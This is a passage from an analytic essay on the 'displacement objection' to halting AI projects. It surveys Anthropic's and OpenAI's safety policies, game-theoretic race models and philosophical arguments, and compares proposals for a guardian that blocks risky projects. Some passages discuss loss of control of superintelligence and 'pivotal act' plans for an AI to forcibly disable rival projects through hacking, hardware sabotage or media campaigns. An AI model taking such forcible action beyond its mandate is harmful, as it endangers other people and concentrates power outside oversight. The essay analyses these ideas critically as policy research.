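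Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the earliest such policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

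Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's reason is the displacement objection. It says the level of catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least protected developers would "set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer contribute to safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

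In place of the general pledge, the policy makes two narrower promises to delay. They concern models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress or do comparable work in other sensitive fields:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
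- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises fit the formula. When Anthropic is far ahead, $h$ is close to zero, so little is lost by waiting. When all the competitors are careful, $R$ is not much worse than $A$, so it matters little if one of them goes first. The policy contains no promise to delay in the remaining case, where competitors are close behind and careless. In that case, though, a developer's own model may also be dangerous, and the pressure to release it is greatest.

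If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks anyway, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with those competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance, must approve the risk report. But the policy does not set a figure for how likely a competitor must be to move, or how much worse it must be, for the argument to be good enough.

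Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, says the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where neither promise applies. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that moving from an unconditional to a conditional policy was a massive change, and that if the company had always meant its commitment to depend on others, it could have written that from the start.

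OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already adopted a clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers what to do if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes that if it can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it could adjust its own requirements, on the following conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
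- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's clause responds to what a rival has already done, while Anthropic's policy also prepares for what rivals are likely to do. That makes OpenAI's clause harder to abuse, since a released system is easier to check than a forecast. Its test of overall risk also rightly measures how much danger OpenAI would add to what is already there. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer should prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. But a single reckless developer could still lower the standard for the others, because each could drop to just above that developer's level.

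The clause may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its models had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still applied the framework to that model, Astra, and declared it the first to reach the threshold.

OpenAI has also held back without waiting for its competitors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run of that kind. So a leading developer can stop for a while on its own, at least after a serious incident. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that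 OpenAI described a pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. It also reports that the company argued a laboratory can lose ground by holding back alone, and proposed common rules for all laboratories. The disadvantage is OpenAI's own claim, and the summary gives no figure for it.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the displacement objection. They earn money from new models, and they would earn more under a policy that lets them continue when competitors do than under one that makes them stop alone. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic was worth about 380 billion dollars when it changed its policy, and that the company admitted that keeping too rigidly to its earlier approach could leave it behind its rivals. The argument may still be right, but a developer's statement that somebody worse would otherwise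 go first is weak evidence without independent information about the competitors.

Calls for restraint can also serve a company's interests. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leading laboratories' demands for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. The same article reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China get ahead, which applies the displacement objection to a whole country.

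## The case against giving way to race arguments

Almost any government or company could give Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown, so a guardian that accepted it from everyone would block very little. Several writers on AI have argued that "somebody worse will do it first" is usually a bad reason for going ahead. They have states and companies in mind, but a guardian deciding whether to let a careful actor proceed has to judge the same claim.

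### Why the rival may not rush

In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could each build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. One country puts the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds the system first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If humanity survives, whichever country built it first shapes the world order.

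If the competitor is sure to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too, because being first lowers the risk of extinction and leaves a better world for the survivors. But if the competitor holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and a stronger position afterwards may not be worth that.

This makes the situation different from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In Carlsmith's example, the best choice depends on what the other country does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will hunt the stag only if they trust the other to do the same. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both stable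 outcomes, since neither hunter gains by switching alone.

Carlsmith gives risks but no payoffs, so suppose that a world led by one's own country is worth 1, a world led by the competitor 0.5, and extinction 0. If neither rushes, the resulting order lies halfway between the two, at 0.75. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose also that each country thinks it is the safer one. Its expected payoffs are then:

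| | The other holds back | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 |

Holding back is better if the chance that the other country rushes is below about 54 percent. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent will rush, and its competitor, seeing this, will rush too, although both would have preferred restraint. Carlsmith warns that predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling in this way, and that a credible willingness to hold back makes mutual restraint more likely. A guardian that permits a project because the rival is supposedly certain to go ahead may therefore give the rival its reason to do so.

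Carlsmith adds that rushing can be a mistake even when a competitor rushes, if doing so creates extra risk. Suppose both countries finish their systems and each system can fail independently. Humanity then survives only if both turn out well, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. Joining the race is now worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, less than the 0.20 from staying out, so holding back is best whatever the other country does.

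As Carlsmith acknowledges, some actors fit neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma. An actor that doesn't believe in the danger will rush no matter what it expects others to do, unlike a player in a stag hunt, and wouldn't want everyone to slow down, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Showing restraint will not reassure such a rival, because it isn't afraid. But if the rival would have gone ahead at the same speed anyway, blocking the careful actor doesn't shift any work to it.

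### Which premises the critics reject

The displacement objection holds only if stopping the careful actor makes the rival more likely to move, the rival's success would do serious or lasting harm, and the world would be much better off if the careful actor went first.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the last of these for superintelligence. They grant that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage makes the attempt so dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If the project survives, its builders may lose control of the system. It can give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow extremely fast, which is when control methods are most likely to fail. If the builders keep control, a handful of people would hold enough power to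 overthrow their own country's democracy.

A state could escape the danger of war if its rival had not noticed what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any of these would help much, because a rival that hasn't noticed isn't racing, data centres on this scale are hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be so close behind that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

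Katzke and Futerman also deny that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. Their payoff table describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's figure comes first. Read that way, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will, compared with 46 percent in the example built on Carlsmith's risks. They conclude that inspections to enforce a treaty could work even if they were far from perfect. The 11 percent comes from illustrative figures, but in general, the worse a race would be for everyone, the less trust each side needs to hold back.

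The argument is specific to a technology that would overturn the military balance. It has little bearing on the vaccine programme or the cooling test, because nobody would bomb the careful actor for going first in those cases.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, mainly reject the premise that the rival will race regardless. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means for them an AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, which is how they think supporters of a race see the situation, and change its payoffs in three steps. The figures are for one state, and only their order matters:

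| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence bring benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row, but there it still ties with holding back if the other state holds back, and does better if the other state races. So their case depends heavily on the final step, and on whether rival states can cooperate or deter each other. They point to Cold War agreements as evidence that cooperation is possible. They are less sure about deterrence by threats to sabotage each other's AI projects, because it could escalate into war.

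In every row of the table, a state whose rival is certain to race does better by racing than by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what such a state should do, partly because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. They consider the case unrealistic. They argue that no actor is certain to race no matter what, and that a state that starts racing gives others a reason to follow. In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries.

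In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) repeat the argument with newer evidence and say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, an American guardian that lets a developer go ahead for fear of China may itself start the race. But outsiders can observe only part of Chinese policy, and that policy can change faster than a guardian's rules.

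In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri mainly disputes the premise that a lead lasts. He criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop safety rules until it has won the AI race. He reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public ranking shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. He concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks for an advantage of a few months.

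A short lead affects a guardian's decision in two opposite ways. A rival that goes first can't dominate for long, so its success does less lasting harm. But if the rival is only a few months behind, even a brief hold may let it go first. A short lead also doesn't protect against an accident, which may take only a day.

Abiri also argues that safety rules slow developers less than they claim, and that racing without rules makes a country less secure. He means rules such as licensing, disclosure and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. A company can often comply with these and keep working, so his point about speed doesn't support letting a protective AI stop a project completely.

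### When every applicant is the careful one

Even if a worse rival is sometimes a good reason for a guardian to give permission, everybody would offer that reason. Abiri documents how widely companies and governments already use it. In 2025 submissions to the American government, OpenAI warned that China's ruling party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and said that state laws on AI might undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, so the argument can also be used against rules unrelated to catastrophes.

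Chinese officials describe the contest in much the same way. At the United Nations in 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. In the same month, China published rules for generative AI without the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Scholars whom Abiri cites think competition with other countries influenced that decision, though he notes that Beijing's internal discussions are hard to see.

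The guardian can't use a claim that every applicant makes to identify the careful ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants are more careful than their rivals, and that all 100 say they are. An applicant picked at random still has only a 30 percent chance of being one of the careful ones. The applicants may well be sincere, but the groups most confident in their own safety are the most likely to apply, and some of them will be wrong. Carlsmith notes that the argument for rushing becomes more complicated for a country that is worse at safety than its competitor, but few governments are likely to describe themselves that way.

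The problem gets worse if two countries each have a guardian. Suppose each guardian accepts its own developer's estimate of a 1 percent risk and believes the foreign project carries a 4 percent risk. Both permit their own developers to go ahead, which is sensible for each guardian alone but allows the race that the rule was meant to make safer. If neither project prevents the other, the true risk is 4 percent for each, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 8 percent.

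Yielding to the claim also gives applicants bad incentives. A developer could win permission by making its own project safer or by exaggerating how fast and reckless its rival is, and exaggerating is usually easier. A guardian that refused to consider any such claim would remove this incentive, but it would also turn away applicants who were telling the truth.

### If I don't do it, somebody else will

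Philosophers discussed this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover gave the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this research, but says somebody else would take the job. Glover objected that the same excuse would cover a hired assassin, since somebody else would take that job too.

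Glover nevertheless thought that outcomes matter most, so he couldn't simply dismiss the excuse. If the result is the same whoever takes the job, it is hard to say what a refusal achieves. He replied that people tend to overlook some consequences, such as the example they set. One scientist's refusal may encourage others to refuse, just as a country that holds back may encourage its rival to do the same.

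In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. George resembles a careful actor with a less careful rival, and if only outcomes matter, he should accept. Williams thought this conclusion was too quick, because each person is especially responsible for what he does himself, more than for what he fails to prevent others from doing.

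Similarly, Carlsmith mentions that an actor may drop out of a race because it finds being the one to destroy humanity unacceptable, even if somebody else is going to do it anyway. He adds that an actor may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even if it doesn't expect them all to do so. He also notes that both reasons are limited, because whoever stays in the race still poses the danger.

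Derek Parfit offered another reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people shooting a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the victim died, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two countries that each race because the other is racing are in a similar position. Each can say that its own restraint would have achieved little, but if both had held back, the risk in Carlsmith's example would have been 10 percent.

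Suppose a guardian permits a project with a 1 percent risk of disaster to prevent a rival's project with a 4 percent risk, and the permitted project causes a disaster. The guardian bears some responsibility, because it could have stopped the project and stopping such projects is its task. But unlike George, it doesn't do the dangerous work itself, so Williams's objection applies more strongly to the developer.

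The guardian can be responsible for a disaster without being to blame for it. If the forecast was sound, the guardian exposed people to a smaller risk than they would otherwise have faced. It also didn't sacrifice one group for another if both disasters would threaten the same people. A doctor who recommends a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect is in a similar position, though the public can't refuse this project the way a patient can refuse a vaccine.

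The decision then depends on the forecast of what the rival will do. The previous section's calculation shows that, if an investigation during the hold would catch every disaster, permitting the project is safer only when blocking it would raise the rival's chance of moving by more than 25 percentage points. A guardian that permits the project merely because a rival might do it first has accepted the 1 percent risk of disaster without enough reason, and deserves blame if the disaster happens.

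The people who run the guardian may have the opposite bias, toward blocking even when permission would be safer. If a project they permitted goes wrong, everyone can see who approved it. If they block a careful actor and a rival then causes a disaster, most people will blame the rival.

### What holding back can cost

Katzke and Futerman give an example that counts against a strict rule. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If it doesn't build the system, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A state that regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad will go ahead.

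The calculation is different for humanity as a whole. If half of the Chinese cases ended in loss of control, the risk of that outcome would be 10 percent either way. If fewer did, building would put human survival at greater risk. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton's response to the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. A guardian that agreed with Compton would block many projects that a state has good reason to want.

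But slavery that never ended would also be a catastrophe, and Carlsmith makes the strongest point for the other side. He writes that restraint can make democratic countries lose their lead over authoritarian ones, which might in the extreme case gain permanent military and economic dominance. This could happen if only democracies regulated their developers, or if a pause gave the others time to catch up. Safety checks could contribute too, because the staff of an international body that approved new systems might need to see how they worked, and might pass the details to a rival government.

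Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an actor with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. He expects this progress to slow if the pause reduces research and the computing power for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

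Carlsmith thinks that discussions of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. He doubts that either of two objections justifies ignoring it. Some people may doubt that such rule could be anywhere near as bad as extinction, and others may think it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence because nobody could control one.

Which game the two countries are playing also depends on how bad it would be for the rival to lead. In the payoffs invented above, a world led by the rival was worth 0.5. If that value falls below about 0.11, restraint on both sides is worth less than the 0.50 from rushing alone, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People who think life under the rival would be hardly better than extinction therefore have little reason to rely on trust, and need a treaty with real penalties or a guardian that covers both sides.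 Carlsmith still wants governments to develop the means to restrain AI, but he accepts that the drawbacks of using them could outweigh the benefits, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

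## Proposals for blocking selectively

A guardian has options between blocking every doubtful project and giving way whenever an applicant names a rival. It could block only some actors, or block them only for a time or on certain terms. Five rules would do this. The first four are adapted for this comparison from company policies and arguments about AI, and are not published designs for a guardian. People have advocated the fifth, which would extend the guardian's reach to everyone.

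### Block only where the guardian can also stop the rivals

Under a reach test, the guardian does the following before it blocks a careful actor:

1. It lists everyone who could carry out the same project before an investigation is finished.
2. It strikes out those it could detect and stop.
3. If anybody is left on the list, it lets the careful actor go ahead.

In the case of the AI developer, the guardian runs inside a cloud company and has no control over the competitor's data centres abroad. It would therefore permit the training, which carries a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, because a block might lead to a less careful attempt with a 6 percent risk. That is the right decision if the competitor wouldn't train its own model once the developer had gone first. But if the competitor would train its model anyway, and the two risks are independent, permitting the training raises the chance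 of catastrophe from 6 to almost 9 percent. The guardian needs to know which rivals would act because of the block, but the list includes every rival that could act.

The test also permits too much when the guardian can block almost everyone. In the earlier example with twenty equally good judges, blocking nineteen cut the chance of the harmful project from 97 to 16 percent. Under a reach test, the guardian would let those nineteen proceed because it couldn't stop the twentieth. In a less crude version, the guardian would give permission only if blocking raised the rival's chance of moving by more than a set amount. But it would then need the calculation with $h$ and $R$ again, which relies on guesses about rivals.

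Developers have a reason to leave a guardian's reach under any rule. The reach test gives them another, because one capable laboratory abroad is enough to stop the guardian from blocking anyone at home. Competing developers would share an interest in funding such a laboratory, and members of a treaty might quietly welcome a powerful state's refusal to sign. The guardian could ignore rivals that an applicant owns or funds, but only if it can trace the money.

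The default also matters when nobody knows what rivals are doing. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced strict safeguards that the company could lower with weaker ones that it might raise. So if the company doesn't know what its competitors are doing, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, where previously the strict ones did. A guardian with a reach test must also choose a default. Blocking unless the applicant can show that a rival is out of reach would be safer, but it favours applicants who are good at making that case.

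### End the hold when a rival catches up

The guardian could impose a hold instead of a veto, and review the hold early if a rival advances. Carlsmith argues that restraint should be more like a series of checks, one before each new level of AI, than like one long pause. He adds that the safety standards for passing these checks may need to change if "unapproved projects are catching up". He also describes a version for a single developer, which he calls burning a lead. A developer that is well ahead slows down to work on safety for as long as its lead allows.

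The AI developer's competitor finished its model six months after the block. If the developer needs four months for its own training, including the outside tests, a hold of less than two months would still let it finish first. The guardian would have to complete its investigation in that time. It would also have to determine the competitor's lag, the time by which its capability trails the leader's, before the competitor finished.

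How fast the investigation progresses matters as much as how dangerous the project is. Carlsmith considers an ideal world where everybody stops together. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year, and assumes a safe superintelligence would remove it. For someone who cares about civilisation as a whole, another year's delay is then worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

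A hold is harder to justify when there is a rival. Suppose that each month of the hold adds 2 percentage points to the chance that the competitor goes first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 6 percent if it does, rather than 3 percent. Each month then adds 0.06 percentage points of risk, or about 0.7 a year. For the hold to be worth starting, the investigation has to lower the developer's 3 percent risk by more than about 0.8 points a year. Good research might achieve that, but an understaffed agency reading documents probably would not.

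The main weakness of an expiring hold is that a rival's progress can lead the guardian to release a project without any new evidence that it is safe. The guardian would then release the least understood projects when the race was closest and the developer had the least time for precautions. It could keep blocking projects that the investigation had found dangerous, and let the hold expire only for those whose safety was still undecided. But an applicant who expected a bad result would still have a reason to prolong the investigation until the hold expired.

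An applicant would also have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress, or to speed it up by publishing research. Exaggeration is hard to punish, because once the guardian has given permission, nobody sees what the rival would have done after a longer hold. A rival that wants the careful actor to stay blocked will instead hide its progress for as long as it can. If the end date were published, the rival would also know how early it has to move.

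The guardian could instead wait until a rival has released a dangerous system, which is the trigger in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. That would leave less room for exaggeration, but the rival would already have moved.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause also had an exception, in a footnote, although many readers took the pledge to be unconditional. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, the exception applied as soon as another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI warns that using the exception would have given the company "a perverse incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,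 Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its pledge was binding. A guardian's exceptions would need to be prominent enough for everyone to know about them, and hard to widen later.

### Supply the protection in another way

When a guardian blocks a dangerous project that would also have protected people, it could provide that protection another way. In the pathogen case, it would still forbid the scientists to grow the modified virus, but it would help them design a vaccine from harmless fragments, or pay for air filters and for treatments that work against many viruses. The country would then have some defence if the foreign laboratory's virus leaked.

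The substitute has to be good enough and arrive in time. Suppose the original vaccine would be ready in twelve months and prevent 80 percent of deaths, while the substitute would be ready in six months and prevent 40 percent. If the virus leaks in the ninth month, the substitute is much better because the original vaccine isn't ready yet. If it leaks in the eighteenth month, blocking the original project will have halved the country's protection.

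Turchin and colleagues discuss two similar ideas for AI. One is to create a "reactive" AI, which lets others build advanced AI but limits the damage their systems can do. The other is to sell safety tools to other developers, who would have a selfish reason to buy them because nobody wants to lose control of their own system. The tools could reach rivals whom no guardian can block. But Turchin and colleagues point out that the buyer could use them to make an AI pursue dangerous or selfish goals more reliably.

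A good defence also weakens the case for blocking. In the calculation with $A$ and $W$, a disaster cost 500, and the guardian could accept a 14 percent chance that the rival would go first. Suppose a defence halves the damage from any disaster, whoever causes it. The rival's project becomes less harmful, with $R$ rising from −20 to −10, but the careful actor's project also becomes safer, and $A$ rises from 4.9 to 7.4. The threshold falls to

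$$h < \frac{8.91 - 7.4}{8.91 + 10} \approx 0.08$$

Once the defence is ready, the guardian should therefore permit the careful actor's project in more cases. If it supplied substitutes but kept blocking just as strictly, it would waste part of the substitutes' benefit.

The guardian can't offer a substitute when only the blocked work can produce the knowledge. A substitute is also little use to an applicant who wanted something other than protection. A company that wants to sell the most capable model, for example, won't be content with a safer product that everyone gets. The rule also requires a guardian capable enough to do the applicant's work by other means, and such a guardian might be more dangerous than many of the projects it blocks. The rule could also encourage people to propose frightening projects to get the substitute, or to neglect their own defences because they expect the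 guardian to provide them.

### Permit careful actors in stages

The guardian could also give actors more freedom as they prove that they are careful. AI companies already do something like this when they give vetted cyber defenders access to abilities that other customers can't use. In the cooling case, the guardian would let the coalition release a tenth of the planned particles and permit the next tenth only if the results matched the forecast. If the outsider state later began its own programme, the coalition would at least have some measurements and a working monitoring system.

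Carlsmith thinks approval of this kind could work well within one country. A developer would present its safety argument to a government body that doesn't build AI, and would need that body's approval before the next dangerous step. The body would see trade secrets, but rules would bar its staff from passing them to competitors. Anthropic also says that third parties should ultimately judge such arguments for all leading developers, and that countries should harmonise their standards so that they don't compete by weakening them. But GovAI notes that under Anthropic's current policy, the company still sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

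Every applicant claims to be the careful one, so the rule depends on how accurately those claims are checked. Suppose again that 30 of 100 applicants are more careful than their rivals. A check that passes 90 percent of these and 20 percent of the others lets through 27 careful applicants and 14 others, so about a third of the permits go to applicants who should have been blocked. A second check of the same quality would reduce this to about a tenth, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. In practice, an applicant who has learned how to pass one inspection will probably pass the next.

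A permit based on how an applicant behaves today has two weaknesses. The applicant may be feigning restraint, and even an accurate check may go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies both problems in asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gladly act restrained at first, because it could gain so much more later. A sincere government may be replaced, or may change its aims once it has overwhelming power.

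Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make breaking the promise difficult or impossible, whatever the government later wanted. Similarly, the guardian could set limits that don't depend on its ability to judge character. It could allow the coalition to buy only enough particles for the test, or require the AI developer to train on machines that the guardian can switch off.

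If the states are hostile, inspectors might also pass what they learn to a rival government, and that government's hidden project would shorten the time a joint pause could safely last. Carlsmith considers sharing all methods openly, but the leading country would lose its lead in know-how, and he thinks its security services would find that hard to accept. He hopes AI might one day help with the checking while revealing less.

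This rule gives developers the best incentives of the four so far, because becoming more careful is one way to get a permit. But it would also encourage them to spend money on whatever the inspectors measure, which would be easier for established companies with large compliance departments than for newcomers, even careful ones.

### Bring everyone within reach

If the guardian could stop every rival, the displacement objection would no longer apply. Countries could try to stop all rivals by agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario called "Off Switch and Halt", in which the world first builds the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. This may eventually lead to a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems, lasting until experts had good reason to think progress could resume without catastrophic risk.

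Carlsmith thinks such an agreement could work for a while because advanced AI depends on specialised chips, and a few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. He expects a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. But better algorithms are much harder to detect than data centres, and they steadily reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs. At the recent rate of improvement, even an actor with 1 percent of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four and a half years. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty that banned it but had no effective inspections.

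In the cooling case, the coalition would have to bring the outsider state into the treaty before its harvest failed, perhaps by promising food aid. This would probably be cheaper and safer than threatening its aircraft afterwards. But negotiations can also make matters worse, because a state that expects to come under the guardian in two years has a reason to finish its project before then.

The alternative is to stop rivals by force. Some people in the field had told Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, that the first developer to build a safe, very capable AI should use it to forcibly shut down all other such projects. He argues against this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). By force he means methods that violate, or threaten to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. His examples include hacking competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy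 their hardware and flooding the media with machine-written campaigns against them.

Critch mainly argues that planning this does harm long before anybody acts. The developer has to hire people who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions stop cooperating with it. As the team grows, its members begin to suspect each other. Staff who leave tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors, fearing for their property and even their physical safety, take greater risks to develop the technology first. When the team has the technology, it feels pressure to use it before the others can defend themselves. If Critch is right, a guardian designed to attack rivals could cause displacement before it had blocked anything.

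He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable the hardware running dangerous AI in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear explosion, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. He also agrees that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably produce an AI that causes human extinction. But he thinks it is a mistake to assume that the developer must solve this alone. It could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could then help bring about regulation.

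The outsiders might see the evidence and do nothing. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes an opponent who thinks that using an AI to spread well-informed arguments would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Critch lists the drawbacks of planning to use force without comparing them with the chance that governments fail to act, so he hasn't shown that force is always the worse choice. But his argument is a strong reason not to let a developer run a guardian that can attack the developer's competitors.

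States can respond to such a threat by attacking first, as Katzke and Futerman warned about superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues consider it very provocative to build an AI that would stop other countries' projects, since doing so could count as an act of war. Patell and Guest add that fear of dominance alone might provoke an attack, even if dominance was technically impossible. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Keeping the guardian under private control may not reassure anyone. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat human champions at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

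Complete reach is also dangerous because of the power it gives whoever controls it. The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, disputes the common assumption that delay is the only downside of slowing AI down. Whoever controlled the world's computing power would necessarily be very powerful, so the result depends on how the slowdown is enforced. Carlsmith's most salient worry about restraint is the concentration of power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or block a technology without owning it, as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. No neutral body has that role between states, and the country able to stop everyone else's AI would probably be the one with the most powerful AI of its own.

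Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and giving their powers an end date. He notes that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power. If the oversight powers expire, rivals are free again and may have made hidden progress in the meantime, but if the people who hold the powers can renew them, the powers may never expire.

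### What the guardian would need to know

A useful reach test needs an estimate of how much of a blocked actor's work would move to rivals and whether the remaining rivals would speed up or slow down.

How long a hold can last depends on how far the rival is behind the careful actor. If the hold runs longer than that, the harm depends on how long the advantage of going first lasts. To use substitutes or staged permits, the guardian has to know the defensive window, which is the time left to put a protection in place before the threat arrives.

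## How much activity moves beyond the guardian's reach

Climate economists have spent years measuring something very similar to displacement. When a country makes its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, some production may move to countries that don't charge, and emissions rise there. Economists call this carbon leakage and express it as a rate:

$$L = \frac{\text{rise in emissions abroad}}{\text{cut in emissions at home}}$$

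If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and the policy causes 27 extra tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 27 percent. A displacement rate for a guardian works the same way:

$$D = \frac{\text{extra activity by rivals because of the block}}{\text{activity by careful actors that the block prevents}}$$

If a guardian stops ten training runs and rivals start three that they would not otherwise have started, the displacement rate is 30 percent. Runs the rivals had planned anyway don't count, even if they take place during the block.

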